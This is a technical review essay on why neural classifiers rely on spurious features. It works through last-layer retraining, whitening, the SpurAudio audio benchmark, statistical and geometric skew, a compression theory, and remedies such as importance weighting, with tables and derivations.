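Zhang and colleagues say the students matched their teachers on familiar data, which is true of the ImageNet ResNets and of Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. On DomainNet and iWildCam, and for the ViT on ImageNet, the students were clearly worse even on familiar data, so part of their deficit on shifted data may come from incomplete copying. The ResNet-101 is a cleaner case because the student matched its teacher on familiar images but scored 10 points lower on shifted ones.

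They argue that spurious correlations can't explain such a gap, since any correlation between the teacher's representation and the label should affect teacher and student alike. But this argument overlooks correlations between the image and the representation. If most cows in the student's training images stand on grass, the student can use the grass to predict how the teacher represents a cow. The teacher learned from much more varied images and may not use the grass. The distillation results show that a good training target isn't enough, but they don't rule out spurious correlations as a cause of the gap.

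The evidence from individual neurons is also indirect. The students' neurons distinguished between classes more strongly than those of untrained networks did, but they did so less strongly on shifted data than on unshifted data. Contamination predicts both findings, but any network that learns to recognise objects will probably develop neurons that prefer some classes, and many kinds of failure could weaken that preference.

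### Are these failures due to spurious correlation?

Zhang and colleagues say that feature contamination is fundamentally different from spurious correlation, because the background in their model is independent of the label. Nagarajan and colleagues use "spurious" more broadly. In the shared-input example, they treat the whole sum $x_{\text{core}} + x_{\text{sp}}$ as a spurious feature, because it agrees with the label in every training example but may not in later data.

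The same move would work for contamination, because a contaminated neuron's output also predicts the label in training and becomes less reliable when the background changes. It would also work for almost any other failure, because any classifier's output is correlated with the label in training, and that correlation has weakened if the classifier fails at test time, so a definition this broad describes the failure without explaining it.

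It is more useful to name the feature whose change causes the failure and ask whether that feature was correlated with the label in training. The weak MNIST pixels were correlated with the label, and so was the difference between the colour channels, once projected onto a direction that separates cats from dogs. The tinted images are therefore a real case of spurious correlation, though a well-hidden one. The line in the third channel and the contaminated background were not correlated with the label. They are still spurious features in the worst-case sense, because the best classifier would ignore them, but the classifier learned to use them for some reason other than that they predicted the label. The example where the animals moved towards the boundary had no spurious feature.

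Comparing groups defined by label and background can expose reliance on a correlated feature. But it can miss the failure caused by the line, because the line had the same brightness in every training image and the harm appeared only at a different brightness.

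## Are the core features missing, or learned and then ignored?

In a deep classifier, a feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a final linear layer weights those numbers to predict the label. If a network mislabels cows on sand, the representation may lack usable information about the animal's shape, or the final layer may give that information too little weight. In the second case, changing only the final layer's weights would be enough to repair the network.

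In the earlier example, shape and background are each coded as +1 or −1. If the representation contains both numbers and the final layer gives shape a weight of 0.5 and background a weight of 1, a cow on sand gets a score of −0.5. Changing the weights to 1 and 0 corrects every error. If the representation contains only the background, cows on sand and camels on sand have the same representation, so no final layer can tell them apart.

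A representation can also contain the core feature in a form that a linear layer can't fully use. Suppose the representation is a single number, shape plus twice the background. Its value is 3 for a cow on grass, 1 for a camel on grass, −1 for a cow on sand and −3 for a camel on sand. All four values differ, so the information about shape is still there. But cows and camels alternate along the line, and a linear layer can apply only one threshold, so it can't separate them.

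### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether trained networks have usable core features. Their main procedure works as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the usual imbalanced training data.
2. Discard the final layer, keep everything else fixed, and compute the representation of each example in a held-out set.
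3. Balance the held-out set by keeping every example from its smallest group and an equally large random sample from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these representations, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different random samples, ten times in all, and average the weights.

They used a ResNet-50 for the two image datasets and BERT for the two text datasets. The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The table gives accuracies before and after retraining.

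| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The feature extractor didn't change, so it must already have contained most of the information behind these gains. The retrained layer also learned from held-out examples and their group labels, so the comparison isn't quite a fair test of ERM as a training method, but it still shows that the features were there.

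In a second test, which needs no retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues ran the Waterbirds network on images of birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. A network trained without any minority images scored 38.4% on the ordinary test images and 94% on the grey ones. They also found that the network's output for an image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A typical error on Waterbirds therefore seems to occur when the network recognises the bird but the background has more influence on the output.

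*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports a similar gain on images of skin lesions, where the spurious feature is a coloured patch. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.38% to 85.84%. The paper still questions whether the new layer has stopped using unwanted features, because high accuracy on the four known groups doesn't prove it. Retraining doesn't remove the background from the representation, so even a small remaining weight on it could cause errors when the background is more extreme.

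### Where do the core features come from?

The networks in these experiments had been trained on many images of birds before they were trained on Waterbirds. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this matters by fitting a final layer on balanced data to a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when the feature extractor had also been trained on Waterbirds. ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94.0% without training the feature extractor on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. That version of ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as classes.

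So success on Waterbirds doesn't show that ERM can learn core features from data with a strong spurious correlation, since the network may have had those features before it was trained on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues draw the same conclusion and advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. Training on the target data mattered more on their other image datasets. On CelebA, their highest worst-group accuracy was 88.3% without training on the target data and 92.2% with it.

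They also compared architectures, training 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA and 40 on each of two other datasets, one of satellite images and one of chest X-rays. After retraining the final layer, models with higher average accuracy on the training distribution also had higher worst-group accuracy on every dataset except the X-rays. Before retraining, this relationship was much weaker, and many Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% whatever their average accuracy. Neither vision transformers nor convolutional networks consistently outperformed the other, but pretraining made a large difference. A ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images, even after its final layer was retrained on balanced data.

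Some choices that seem to improve robustness mainly change the final layer. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for ERM. After the final layers of both networks were retrained, Group DRO reached 90.0% and ERM 91.1%. Weight decay had a similar effect on CelebA. Training without it gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterwards. Someone who tested only the original classifiers would have concluded that weight decay improved the features.

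The satellite results need more caution because the training images are older than the held-out and test images, which date from 2016 and 2017, so a new final layer can also adapt to changes over time. On the X-rays, retraining often brought no improvement, and Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original final layer was already weighting the features well. A lack of improvement therefore doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

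### Why does the final layer favour the background?

One possible explanation is that the final layer is fit to representations that have undergone neural collapse, in which all training examples of a class end up with nearly the same representation. That representation would mostly reflect the majority group. New examples would not collapse in this way, so refitting the final layer on held-out data might help even without better group balance.

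In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) proposed this explanation and then found evidence against it. On four standard datasets, the representations didn't collapse even after more than three times the usual training. Retraining on held-out data as imbalanced as the training data gave no clear improvement over ERM.

They then varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups' size, separately for each of the two training stages. They kept the total amount of data constant and gave ERM the held-out examples too. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy when its data was better balanced than the first stage's, and lowered it when worse balanced. The resulting accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained with ERM at the same balance, and the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

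This experiment shows that a network trained on imbalanced data has core features that a final layer trained on balanced data can use. It also shows that a network trained on balanced data still has spurious features, which a final layer trained on imbalanced data will use. Equal groups are not always best, however, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

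Balance explains which data makes the final layer rely on the background, but the layer's own preferences also matter. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, point out that a penalty on the weight norm favours features with a large variance. If $v_k$ is the weight on direction $k$ after scaling that direction to unit variance, and $\lambda_k$ is its original variance, then the squared weight norm is

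$$\|\mathbf{w}\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

To contribute as much to a typical score, a direction with a standard deviation of 5 needs only 4% of the squared weight norm that a direction with a standard deviation of 1 needs. If the background accounts for most of the variation in the representation, the classifier can use it with a small weight norm.

Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the representation so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated. It adds no information, since any linear classifier on the whitened representation corresponds to one on the original. Holstege and colleagues whitened the representations of fine-tuned networks and fitted a new linear layer without balancing the groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher than with the same procedure without whitening. It also rose significantly on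 CelebA but did not change significantly on MultiNLI.

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that part of the failure arises in the final layer, because the two classifiers had the same features and the same imbalanced examples. But this explanation isn't general. On MultiNLI, whitening also moved the classifier towards directions of lower variance, but these weren't more robust. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a classifier may need them to classify some sentence pairs.

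Much of the theory from Holstege and colleagues concerns the max-margin classifier, which a real final layer may not reach. Hill and colleagues trained final layers for ten times the usual number of steps and found that the layers were still some way from the max-margin solution, as expected, because gradient descent converges to it only logarithmically. But the argument about variance also applies to logistic regression with an ordinary weight penalty, which Holstege and colleagues used in their experiments.

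After whitening, the final layer still gives the spurious feature some weight. Holstege and colleagues derive the limiting weights for a model with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise inputs than training examples. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time. If both features have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to a typical majority margin and the spurious one about 0.02. If the standard deviation is 1, the contributions are about 0.40 and 0.24. The spurious feature remains informative when the core feature is noisy, and rescaling can't change that.

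### When a new final layer is not enough

Retraining works less well when the spurious feature is both perfectly correlated with the label and much simpler than the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed a harder object. At 100% correlation, the networks used only the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Even so, a linear layer trained on balanced data could recover the core feature with high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing.

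It did this much less well when the bottom half showed a car or truck from CIFAR-10, but at correlations of 99% and 95% it almost matched a network trained on the bottom halves alone. A network can therefore represent a feature that has no visible effect on its predictions.

A feature can sometimes be decoded from a network even if training didn't produce it. A network with random weights preserves some information about its input, which may be enough for a linear layer to separate easy classes. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their result with an additional baseline and concluded that the trained networks had learned a non-trivial representation of the core feature.

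*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar case with four classes of CIFAR-10 photographs (cars, trucks, cats and dogs) and a perfectly correlated digit. Retraining the final layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, still well below the baseline of 87.75%. The network separated vehicles from animals much better than it separated cars from trucks or cats from dogs. A core feature can thus be partly missing, with only the coarse distinctions present. The paper suggests that intermediate layers may have lost the finer information, but retraining the last layer would also give a poor result if that information survived in a form a linear layer can't use.

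Kirichenko and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on pictures whose shape suggests one class and whose texture another. A standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. When they retrained its final layer on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had removed the original textures, the figure rose to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The final layer therefore accounts for some of the preference for texture, but most of the difference between 21.4% and 81.4% depends on the features.

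Theory supports both outcomes. The separate groups of neurons in *Complexity Matters* should make retraining the final layer easy. But under the very strong correlation in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, a new final layer would have almost no core feature to use when the training covered by the theorem ends.

If the last layer's inputs have lost the core feature, earlier layers may still have it. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) fits a linear classifier to features from every layer and keeps the most useful ones. On HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions, most of the top 5% of features came from deeper layers and few came from early ones. This gives little support to the idea that early layers hold many core features that later layers lose, at least on that dataset. But the test can miss information in early layers,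 because a linear classifier can't easily use a feature that still needs further processing.

### A gap after the first stage

Other evidence suggests that the problem isn't confined to the end of the network. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 16,378 sound clips. Each clip mixes a foreground sound, such as coughing, with an unrelated background sound, such as a vacuum cleaner, that is 8 decibels quieter.

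The task is few-shot classification, where a classifier learns new classes from one or five labeled clips of each and then labels test clips. In the matched condition, the test clips of each class have the same backgrounds as its labeled clips. In the mismatched condition, their backgrounds can also occur with other classes. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions.

A third condition, in which the new clips had no background, shows that the classifiers use the background as evidence. Accuracy on these clips was higher than in the mismatched condition but lower than in the matched one. If backgrounds only made the sounds harder to hear, accuracy should have been highest on the clips without them.

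To locate the problem, Abu Ayoub and colleagues applied four kinds of classifier to the output of each intermediate stage of two convolutional networks. The table gives the range of gaps across the four classifiers, in percentage points.

| Network and stage | Gap with five labeled clips per class | Gap with one |
|---|---|---|
| Conv64F, first stage | 4.9–7.7 | 5.4–7.6 |
| Conv64F, second stage | 6.5–10.0 | 6.1–7.7 |
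| Conv64F, third stage | 5.5–10.4 | 6.2–8.5 |
| ResNet-12, first block | 5.4–8.2 | 0.1–2.8 |
| ResNet-12, second block | 6.2–7.0 | 0.7–1.5 |
| ResNet-12, third block | 5.8–8.0 | 0.6–3.2 |

With five labeled clips, the gap is clear after the first stage of both networks, but with one clip it is small throughout the ResNet and close to zero for some classifiers. Abu Ayoub and colleagues conclude that the networks encode the spurious correlation throughout, not only in the final representation.

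The results support a weaker claim, that information about the background is available from the first stage on, which is expected because the background is part of the recording. A classifier applied to the raw sound, or to a network with random weights, might also show a gap. Comparing the trained networks with either would show whether training caused any of the gap.

The test also differs from last-layer retraining in the data used to fit the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer to balanced data, so a remaining failure pointed to the features. In SpurAudio's matched and mismatched tests, each class's labeled clips come with that class's own backgrounds. The classifier therefore learns from data that contain the correlation, and it could rely on the background even if the representation contained a perfect core feature. Giving each class labeled clips with the same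 mixture of backgrounds would show whether the core features are missing or ignored.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues also propose a geometric explanation, in which a background shortens the vector that represents a sound but hardly changes its direction. For one method, the average length fell from 83.3 for clean clips to 58.7 for mixed ones, while the average cosine similarity to the clean class average fell only from 0.938 to 0.928. But new clips have backgrounds in both the matched and the mismatched condition, so shortening can explain the gap between the two conditions only if some backgrounds shorten the vectors more than others. These averages don't show whether that happens.

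### Do large pretrained models still fail this way?

The two convolutional networks are small, so Abu Ayoub and colleagues repeated the comparison with large pretrained audio models. They kept each model fixed and changed only the classifier on top. The simplest classifier assigns a clip to the class whose labeled clips have the nearest average representation. Another, Proto-LP, looks at all the unlabeled clips together and spreads labels between neighbouring ones. With five labeled clips per class, the accuracies were:

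| Pretrained model | Nearest average, matched | Nearest average, mismatched | Proto-LP, matched | Proto-LP, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 95.3% | 87.0% | 97.4% | 95.7% |
| AudioMAE | 93.1% | 80.0% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
| AST | 95.9% | 87.4% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.7% | 85.0% | 98.2% | 96.7% |

CLAP learned from pairs of sounds and text, and Qwen2-Audio is a multimodal language model with 7 billion parameters. Large models were much more accurate than the small networks, but pretraining didn't remove the gap, which was between 8 and 13 percentage points with the simplest classifier.

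Proto-LP reduced the gap to between 1.5 and 2.6 points without changing the pretrained model, so the representations must already have contained the core information, and the simpler classifier used it badly. This is the clearest evidence in SpurAudio that features were learned but underused. The comparison favours Proto-LP, though, because it uses a batch of unlabeled clips with ten from each class, which a classifier that receives one recording at a time wouldn't have.

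The results don't support the explanation based on vector length. If backgrounds mainly changed length, a classifier that compares only directions should have a much smaller gap. But Baseline++, which compares only directions, had gaps of 8.7 points on CLAP and 10.4 on Qwen2-Audio, slightly larger than those of the nearest-average classifier. Abu Ayoub and colleagues say that cosine similarity shrinks the gap by an order of magnitude, but their figures for the large models contradict this.

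The design also doesn't show whether geometric or statistical skew is responsible. The labeled clips contain few if any exceptions to the correlation, so there is almost no minority group whose small size or difficulty of fitting could explain the results. The closest case in the theory is the four-point dataset at $p = 1$. The newest of the four models dates from 2024, so the figures describe an earlier generation of audio models.

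The language results described above come from BERT, a 2018 model, although Hill and colleagues published in 2025 and Holstege and colleagues in 2026. On CivilComments, the experiments with group balance indicate that much of BERT's failure arises in the final layer. The MultiNLI results are less conclusive, because whitening didn't help and equal groups were not the best choice. A current language model that classifies text in response to an instruction may have no separately trained final layer for the task, so these results don't carry over to it directly.

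CLIP, which was trained on images and text, lost accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' shifted data. But the shifted ImageNet sets differ from the original in many ways at once, so we can't trace the drop in accuracy to a spurious feature or to the part of the model that uses it.

The same question is harder to answer for reward models. A reward model is usually a language model with a linear layer on top that scores answers, trained to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. If people chose the longer answer in most of the training comparisons, the model may learn to reward length. A high correlation between score and length wouldn't prove that the model is scoring answers wrongly, because a longer answer can be better if it is more complete.

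One could refit only the linear layer on comparisons in which the longer and the shorter answer win equally often. If the model then judged correctness well and no longer favoured length, its representation already contained the features needed to judge correctness. If it still judged correctness badly, the cause could be a missing feature, too few comparisons, or information in a form that a linear layer can't use. Balancing the comparisons would also remove any real advantage of longer answers, so one would first have to decide how much of the preference for length is spurious.

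## Does any one mechanism explain all the failures?

Nagarajan and colleagues' central conclusion is that "no one unique mechanism" accounts for these failures, even in the simplest, easy-to-learn tasks, so we can't expect to fix them all by removing a single cause. Easy-to-learn tasks exclude noisy core features and entangled inputs, so the argument about them rests on two other failures of linear classifiers, each of which occurs without the cause of the other.

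Statistical skew occurs alone when the majority group contains extra copies of its examples. These copies affect gradient descent but not the max-margin classifier. Geometric skew occurs alone in the max-margin classifier. This classifier is the end point of training, so stopping early can't explain why it uses the spurious feature.

The two failures also have different fixes. Deleting the extra copies removes the leftover weight in the four-point data but doesn't change the max-margin classifier in the two-feature example. Adding minority animals at core distance 1 makes that classifier ignore the background, but the four-point data already contain such animals.

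This is good evidence for the claim, but the separation depends on the loss. Lim and colleagues found that under squared loss, the relative sizes of the groups can also affect the final classifier. In the earlier calculation with a core standard deviation of 0.5, raising the majority share from 50% to 95% raises the spurious feature's final contribution from 0 to 0.51, even though both groups have the same core features. In this case, group size and variation act together, and longer training doesn't help. The two skews are separate mechanisms under the logistic and exponential losses, which most of the theory uses.

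### Do the two skews cover every linear failure?

Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that the two skews "likely" capture all the failures of linear models trained by gradient descent on easy-to-learn tasks. The upper bounds in both theorems support this, because each is zero when the corresponding skew is absent. If the minority group needs as large a norm as the whole dataset, then $\kappa = 1$, and the bound on the max-margin classifier's spurious weight, $1/\kappa - 1$, is zero. If the groups are equally large, then $p = 0.5$, and the bound on the spurious weight left by gradient descent, which is proportional to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is also zero.

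The word "likely" is needed because the theorems don't cover every case. The bound for gradient descent assumes that the core features have the same distribution in both groups of the training set, which is a stronger condition than $\kappa = 1$. Suppose the groups are equally large, every majority animal has a core distance of 1, and the minority animals are split evenly between distances of 1 and 4. The nearest animals in both groups are equally far from the boundary, so neither skew is present as defined. But the animals at distance 4 soon have almost no loss, so twice as many majority animals as minority ones still affect the weights. With the exponential loss and $\mathcal{B} = 1$, the spurious weight rises towards $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or about 0.35.

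This counts as a statistical skew among the hard examples only if we widen the definition. In an easy-to-learn task, the groups can differ in this way only by chance, so the difference should be small in a large dataset.

The bounds don't extend to deep networks, which have to learn their core features and have no single weight on the spurious one. The ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 control lost accuracy without either skew, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect many other kinds of failure in deep models. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data, and finds that shallow layers contribute to the failure mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing the core one. A linear classifier given the core features as inputs can't lose them in this way, though it can give them too little weight.

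### Both skews in the obesity data

Nagarajan and colleagues used the obesity data to demonstrate geometric skew as well as statistical skew. The task was to tell lower levels of obesity from higher ones. After they excluded the middle level, 1,892 people remained, 729 of them in the test set. They turned each person's preferred mode of transport into five yes-or-no features and used one, public transport, as the spurious feature. The data had 20 features in total, scaled between −1 and 1.

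In the original training data, public transport agreed with the label for about 47% of people, so it was almost uninformative. The max-margin classifier's weight on it was only 0.008 of the weight norm, and the classifier got every test example right. A biased training set was then selected, in which public transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. Training on this set raised the weight on public transport to 0.12 of the weight norm. The classifier's accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where public transport agreed with the label and 57.2% where it disagreed.

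A shortage of data can't explain a failure confined to one group, even though the biased set was only about half as large as the original training set. Nagarajan and colleagues also checked that the norm needed to fit the data without public transport grew with the number of people, as the geometric explanation requires.

A share of 0.12 seems small for a gap of 42 percentage points. Changing public transport from −1 to 1 shifts the score by only 0.24 times the weight norm, which can reverse predictions only for people near the boundary. But the classifier may rely on transport more than this share suggests. Each person has one preferred mode, so the other four transport features together determine whether it is public transport. Nagarajan and colleagues count these four as core features, although the biased selection can make them predictive too. If these four features were not otherwise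 useful to the classifier, the solution with the smallest norm would spread the weight over all five features, and the total reliance on public transport would be a quarter larger. This overlap also breaks the third condition for an easy-to-learn task.

In the duplicated versions of these data, with majorities of 75% and 85% but no geometric skew, the spurious share was still falling after 10,000 epochs. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 32, that is a training time of about $t = 1{,}560$, at which the four-point formula gives a ratio of spurious to core weight of 0.08 for a 75% majority and 0.12 for an 85% majority. These ratios are only a rough guide because the obesity data are more complicated, but they suggest that statistical skew alone can leave noticeable weight on the spurious feature even after very long training.

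Both skews would affect ordinary gradient descent on the 581 and 10 people. Comparing its result with the max-margin classifier for the same people would show how much finite training adds to the failure.

### Five candidates for a single explanation

Each of the other explanations also fails to cover at least one case:

| Explanation | Case it can't cover | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The spurious feature adds information | Max-margin classifier on digits with an added number | Core features already classify every training digit correctly |
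| Preference for large margins | Gradient descent on the four-point data | The max-margin classifier ignores the background |
| Preference for simple features | Max-margin classifier in the two-feature example | Both features are single numbers in a linear classifier |
| Gradient starvation | Max-margin classifier in the two-feature example | The solution doesn't depend on the path of training |
| Memorisation | Two-layer network on the XOR task | The network gets new examples at every step |

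These cases show that no explanation in the table covers every failure, but any of them may still be the main cause of a particular one. The XOR network of LaBonte and Muthukumar is a counterexample to two of them. Its labels have no noise, so the spurious feature adds no information, and the network never trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples that it could memorise.

Puli and colleagues come closest to proposing a single cause. They attribute shortcut learning on tasks with a perfect core feature to the preference for large margins. The four-point data count against this explanation, and so does a nonlinear case. As *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts, Shah and colleagues found that networks preferred a feature with a linear boundary even when its margin was smaller than that of a feature arranged in three bands. If networks preferred large margins in the input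 space, they would have favored the banded feature.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small set of neurons stores memorised information about minority examples. Suppressing this memorisation during training significantly affected accuracy on minority groups. This supports memorisation as a cause of failure in the networks studied, but it doesn't show that memorisation is the cause in the XOR network.

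Gradient starvation is harder to rule out because the term refers to both an outcome and an explanation for it. The two-feature example fits a loose version of the formal definition by Pezeshki and colleagues, since adding the background lowers the core weight from 1 to 0.4. But a program that solves for the max-margin weights without gradient descent would find the same weights, so the usual explanation, that a shrinking loss leaves too little gradient, does not account for the lower core weight.

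### How far does the geometric argument reach?

The best argument for a single mechanism is that many failures can be redescribed as geometric skew. Nagarajan and colleagues give a geometric explanation for each of their tasks that breaks a condition. They treat two of these tasks, the one with many weak features and the one with the shared input, as special cases of Theorem 1 with no minority group.

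Without a minority group, $\kappa = 0$, and the bound from the proof becomes

$$\mathcal{B}w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{\mathcal{B}\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|}$$

This works well for the weak features. With 10,000 of them and $c = 0.1$, their combined vote acts roughly like one spurious feature with values of ±10, and using the core feature alone requires a norm of 1. The vote must then contribute at least 0.9 to the score.

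The bound is less useful for the shared input, where the sum of the core and spurious features can be as small as 0.5 in absolute value. Setting $\mathcal{B} = 0.5$ gives a lower bound of −1, which is no restriction, although the max-margin classifier puts a weight of 0.4 on the sum. The general idea still applies, because combining the two inputs shortens the weight vector, but the theorem doesn't prove it for this example.

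The geometric argument therefore explains several failures of the max-margin classifier, but it can't explain the leftover weight in the four-point data, where the geometry favours the core feature.

### Learning as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a more general theory. Suppose someone has to send the labels of $N$ images to a person who already has the images. They can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by the extra information needed to correct its predictions. If the rule takes $L$ bits to describe and each label then takes $H$ more bits on average, the total cost is

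$$J = L + N H$$

The theory predicts that a network will use the features of whichever rule has the lowest total cost. A simple rule is cheap to describe but may need many corrections, so the best choice changes as the dataset grows. If the core rule is more complex but more accurate, it becomes cheaper than the spurious rule at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{sp}}}{H_{\text{sp}} - H_{\text{core}}}$$

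An invented example shows two such changes. The last rule uses shape together with complicated clues about which environment an image comes from:

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits per label | Total for 1,000 images | Total for 50,000 | Total for 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 500 | 0.6 | 1,100 | 30,500 | 600,500 |
| Shape | 5,000 | 0.2 | 5,200 | 15,000 | 205,000 |
| Shape and environment clues | 25,000 | 0.1 | 25,100 | 30,000 | 125,000 |

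The learner relies on shape when it has between 11,250 and 200,000 images. Below that range, more data would help it stop relying on colour. Above it, the learner starts to use clues that may fail in a new environment, so limiting the data would have kept it relying on shape alone.

Some tasks have no such range. In the Colored MNIST data of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour alone leaves about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label, and shape alone leaves about 0.81. If the colour rule also has a shorter description, shape alone is not the best rule at any dataset size.

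Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digit images with a colour and a small watermark. They varied how well the features predicted the label and how many watermark patterns a network would have to learn. For each version, they predicted the dataset size at which the best rule changes and compared it with the size at which trained networks changed the feature they mainly relied on. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976.

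This is strong evidence that the theory can predict which feature a network will prefer in this kind of task. But the result explains less than the correlation suggests, because Marty and colleagues estimated each rule's description length by training networks. They shuffled all features except one, trained on growing amounts of data, and added up the excess loss on new examples. A short description therefore means that the network learns the feature from few examples. The experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it prefers when both are present, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

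The theory also fails on the four-point data. Shape and background are equally simple there, and shape predicts every label, so the theory predicts a rule that uses only shape as long as the training set includes any minority examples. But gradient descent still keeps weight on the background. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate rules use separate sets of features, whereas real networks can mix features and move gradually from one to another.

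### A shared description or a shared cause?

Several failures share a cause only if one change would remove them all. The compression theory doesn't meet this standard, since it implies that more data would help in some cases and less in others.

A preference for a low weight norm is another candidate, but norm is only one measure of simplicity, and different measures can disagree. Norms are common proxies for simplicity, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, so this preference might seem to unite large margins, memorisation and simplicity bias. In the two-feature example, the weights (0.4, 0.3) have half the norm of (1, 0), but a rule that uses only the core feature has one weight to store instead of two. A preference for low norm therefore makes this classifier use the background, which a preference for few weights would prevent.

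Other explanations share a preference for whatever reduces the loss fastest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* expresses this in one inequality. In its simplified model, the network initially learns the spurious feature faster than the core one if and only if

$$\beta_{\text{sp}}(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_{\text{core}}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of a feature and $\alpha$ is the majority share. With a 90% majority, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. With a 60% majority, it has to be more than 5 times as strong.

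The inequality combines a feature's strength with statistical skew, but it covers only which feature is learned faster at the start of training. When the two features are equally strong, it never holds for a majority share below 100%, yet statistical skew still leaves some weight on the spurious feature.

Li and colleagues say that their game-theoretic account unifies perspectives from feature learning, optimisation and robustness. Their definition of a shortcut is so broad that almost any imperfect classifier has one, even if its errors come from random mistakes in the training labels. They prove that if a core feature exists and a classifier's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 100%, then some feature is a shortcut relative to the core feature. The classifier's own output will normally qualify, because it is wrong exactly where it conflicts with the core feature.

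One account of how shortcuts arise predicts that the randomness of small batches favours the core feature. But the max-margin classifier in the two-feature example depends only on the training examples, so changing the batch size can't stop it from using the background.

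## Which remedy acts on which mechanism?

A change to the training method helps only if it alters something the failure depends on, such as how much each group counts, where the training examples lie or how long training runs. The two-feature example, with max-margin weights of (0.4, 0.3), is a convenient test because most remedies' effects on it can be worked out by hand.

### Importance weighting and oversampling

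Importance weighting gives the smaller groups more weight in the loss. Oversampling samples examples from those groups more often during training, which has the same effect on average. Both methods need a group label for every training example.

Nagarajan and colleagues propose oversampling as a remedy for statistical skew, though they don't test it. In the four-point data, giving every minority example a weight of $\omega$ changes the value that the spurious weight approaches to

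$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\omega(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.9$, this is 1.10 without weighting, 0 with $\omega = 9$ and −1.10 with $\omega = 81$. The skew disappears at $\omega = 9$, and with a larger weight the classifier treats grass as evidence for a camel.

Because duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, importance weighting can't remove geometric skew from a classifier trained to convergence, and the solution in the two-feature example stays at (0.4, 0.3). But the weights do have an effect along the way. Suppose the training set contains only the nearest animals, with 90% of them in the majority group at core distance 1 and 10% in the minority group at core distance 4. With the exponential loss, small steps and weights that start at zero, the margins are

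$$m_{\text{maj}} = \ln(1+4.5t), \qquad m_{\min} = \ln(1+2\omega t)$$

and the weights follow from the margins:

$$w_{\text{core}} = 0.2\,(m_{\text{maj}} + m_{\min}), \qquad w_{\text{sp}} = 0.4\,m_{\text{maj}} - 0.1\,m_{\min}$$

The table shows the spurious weight divided by the core weight:

| Training time $t$ | No weighting | $\omega = 9$ | $\omega = 81$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 1.23 | 0 | −0.43 |
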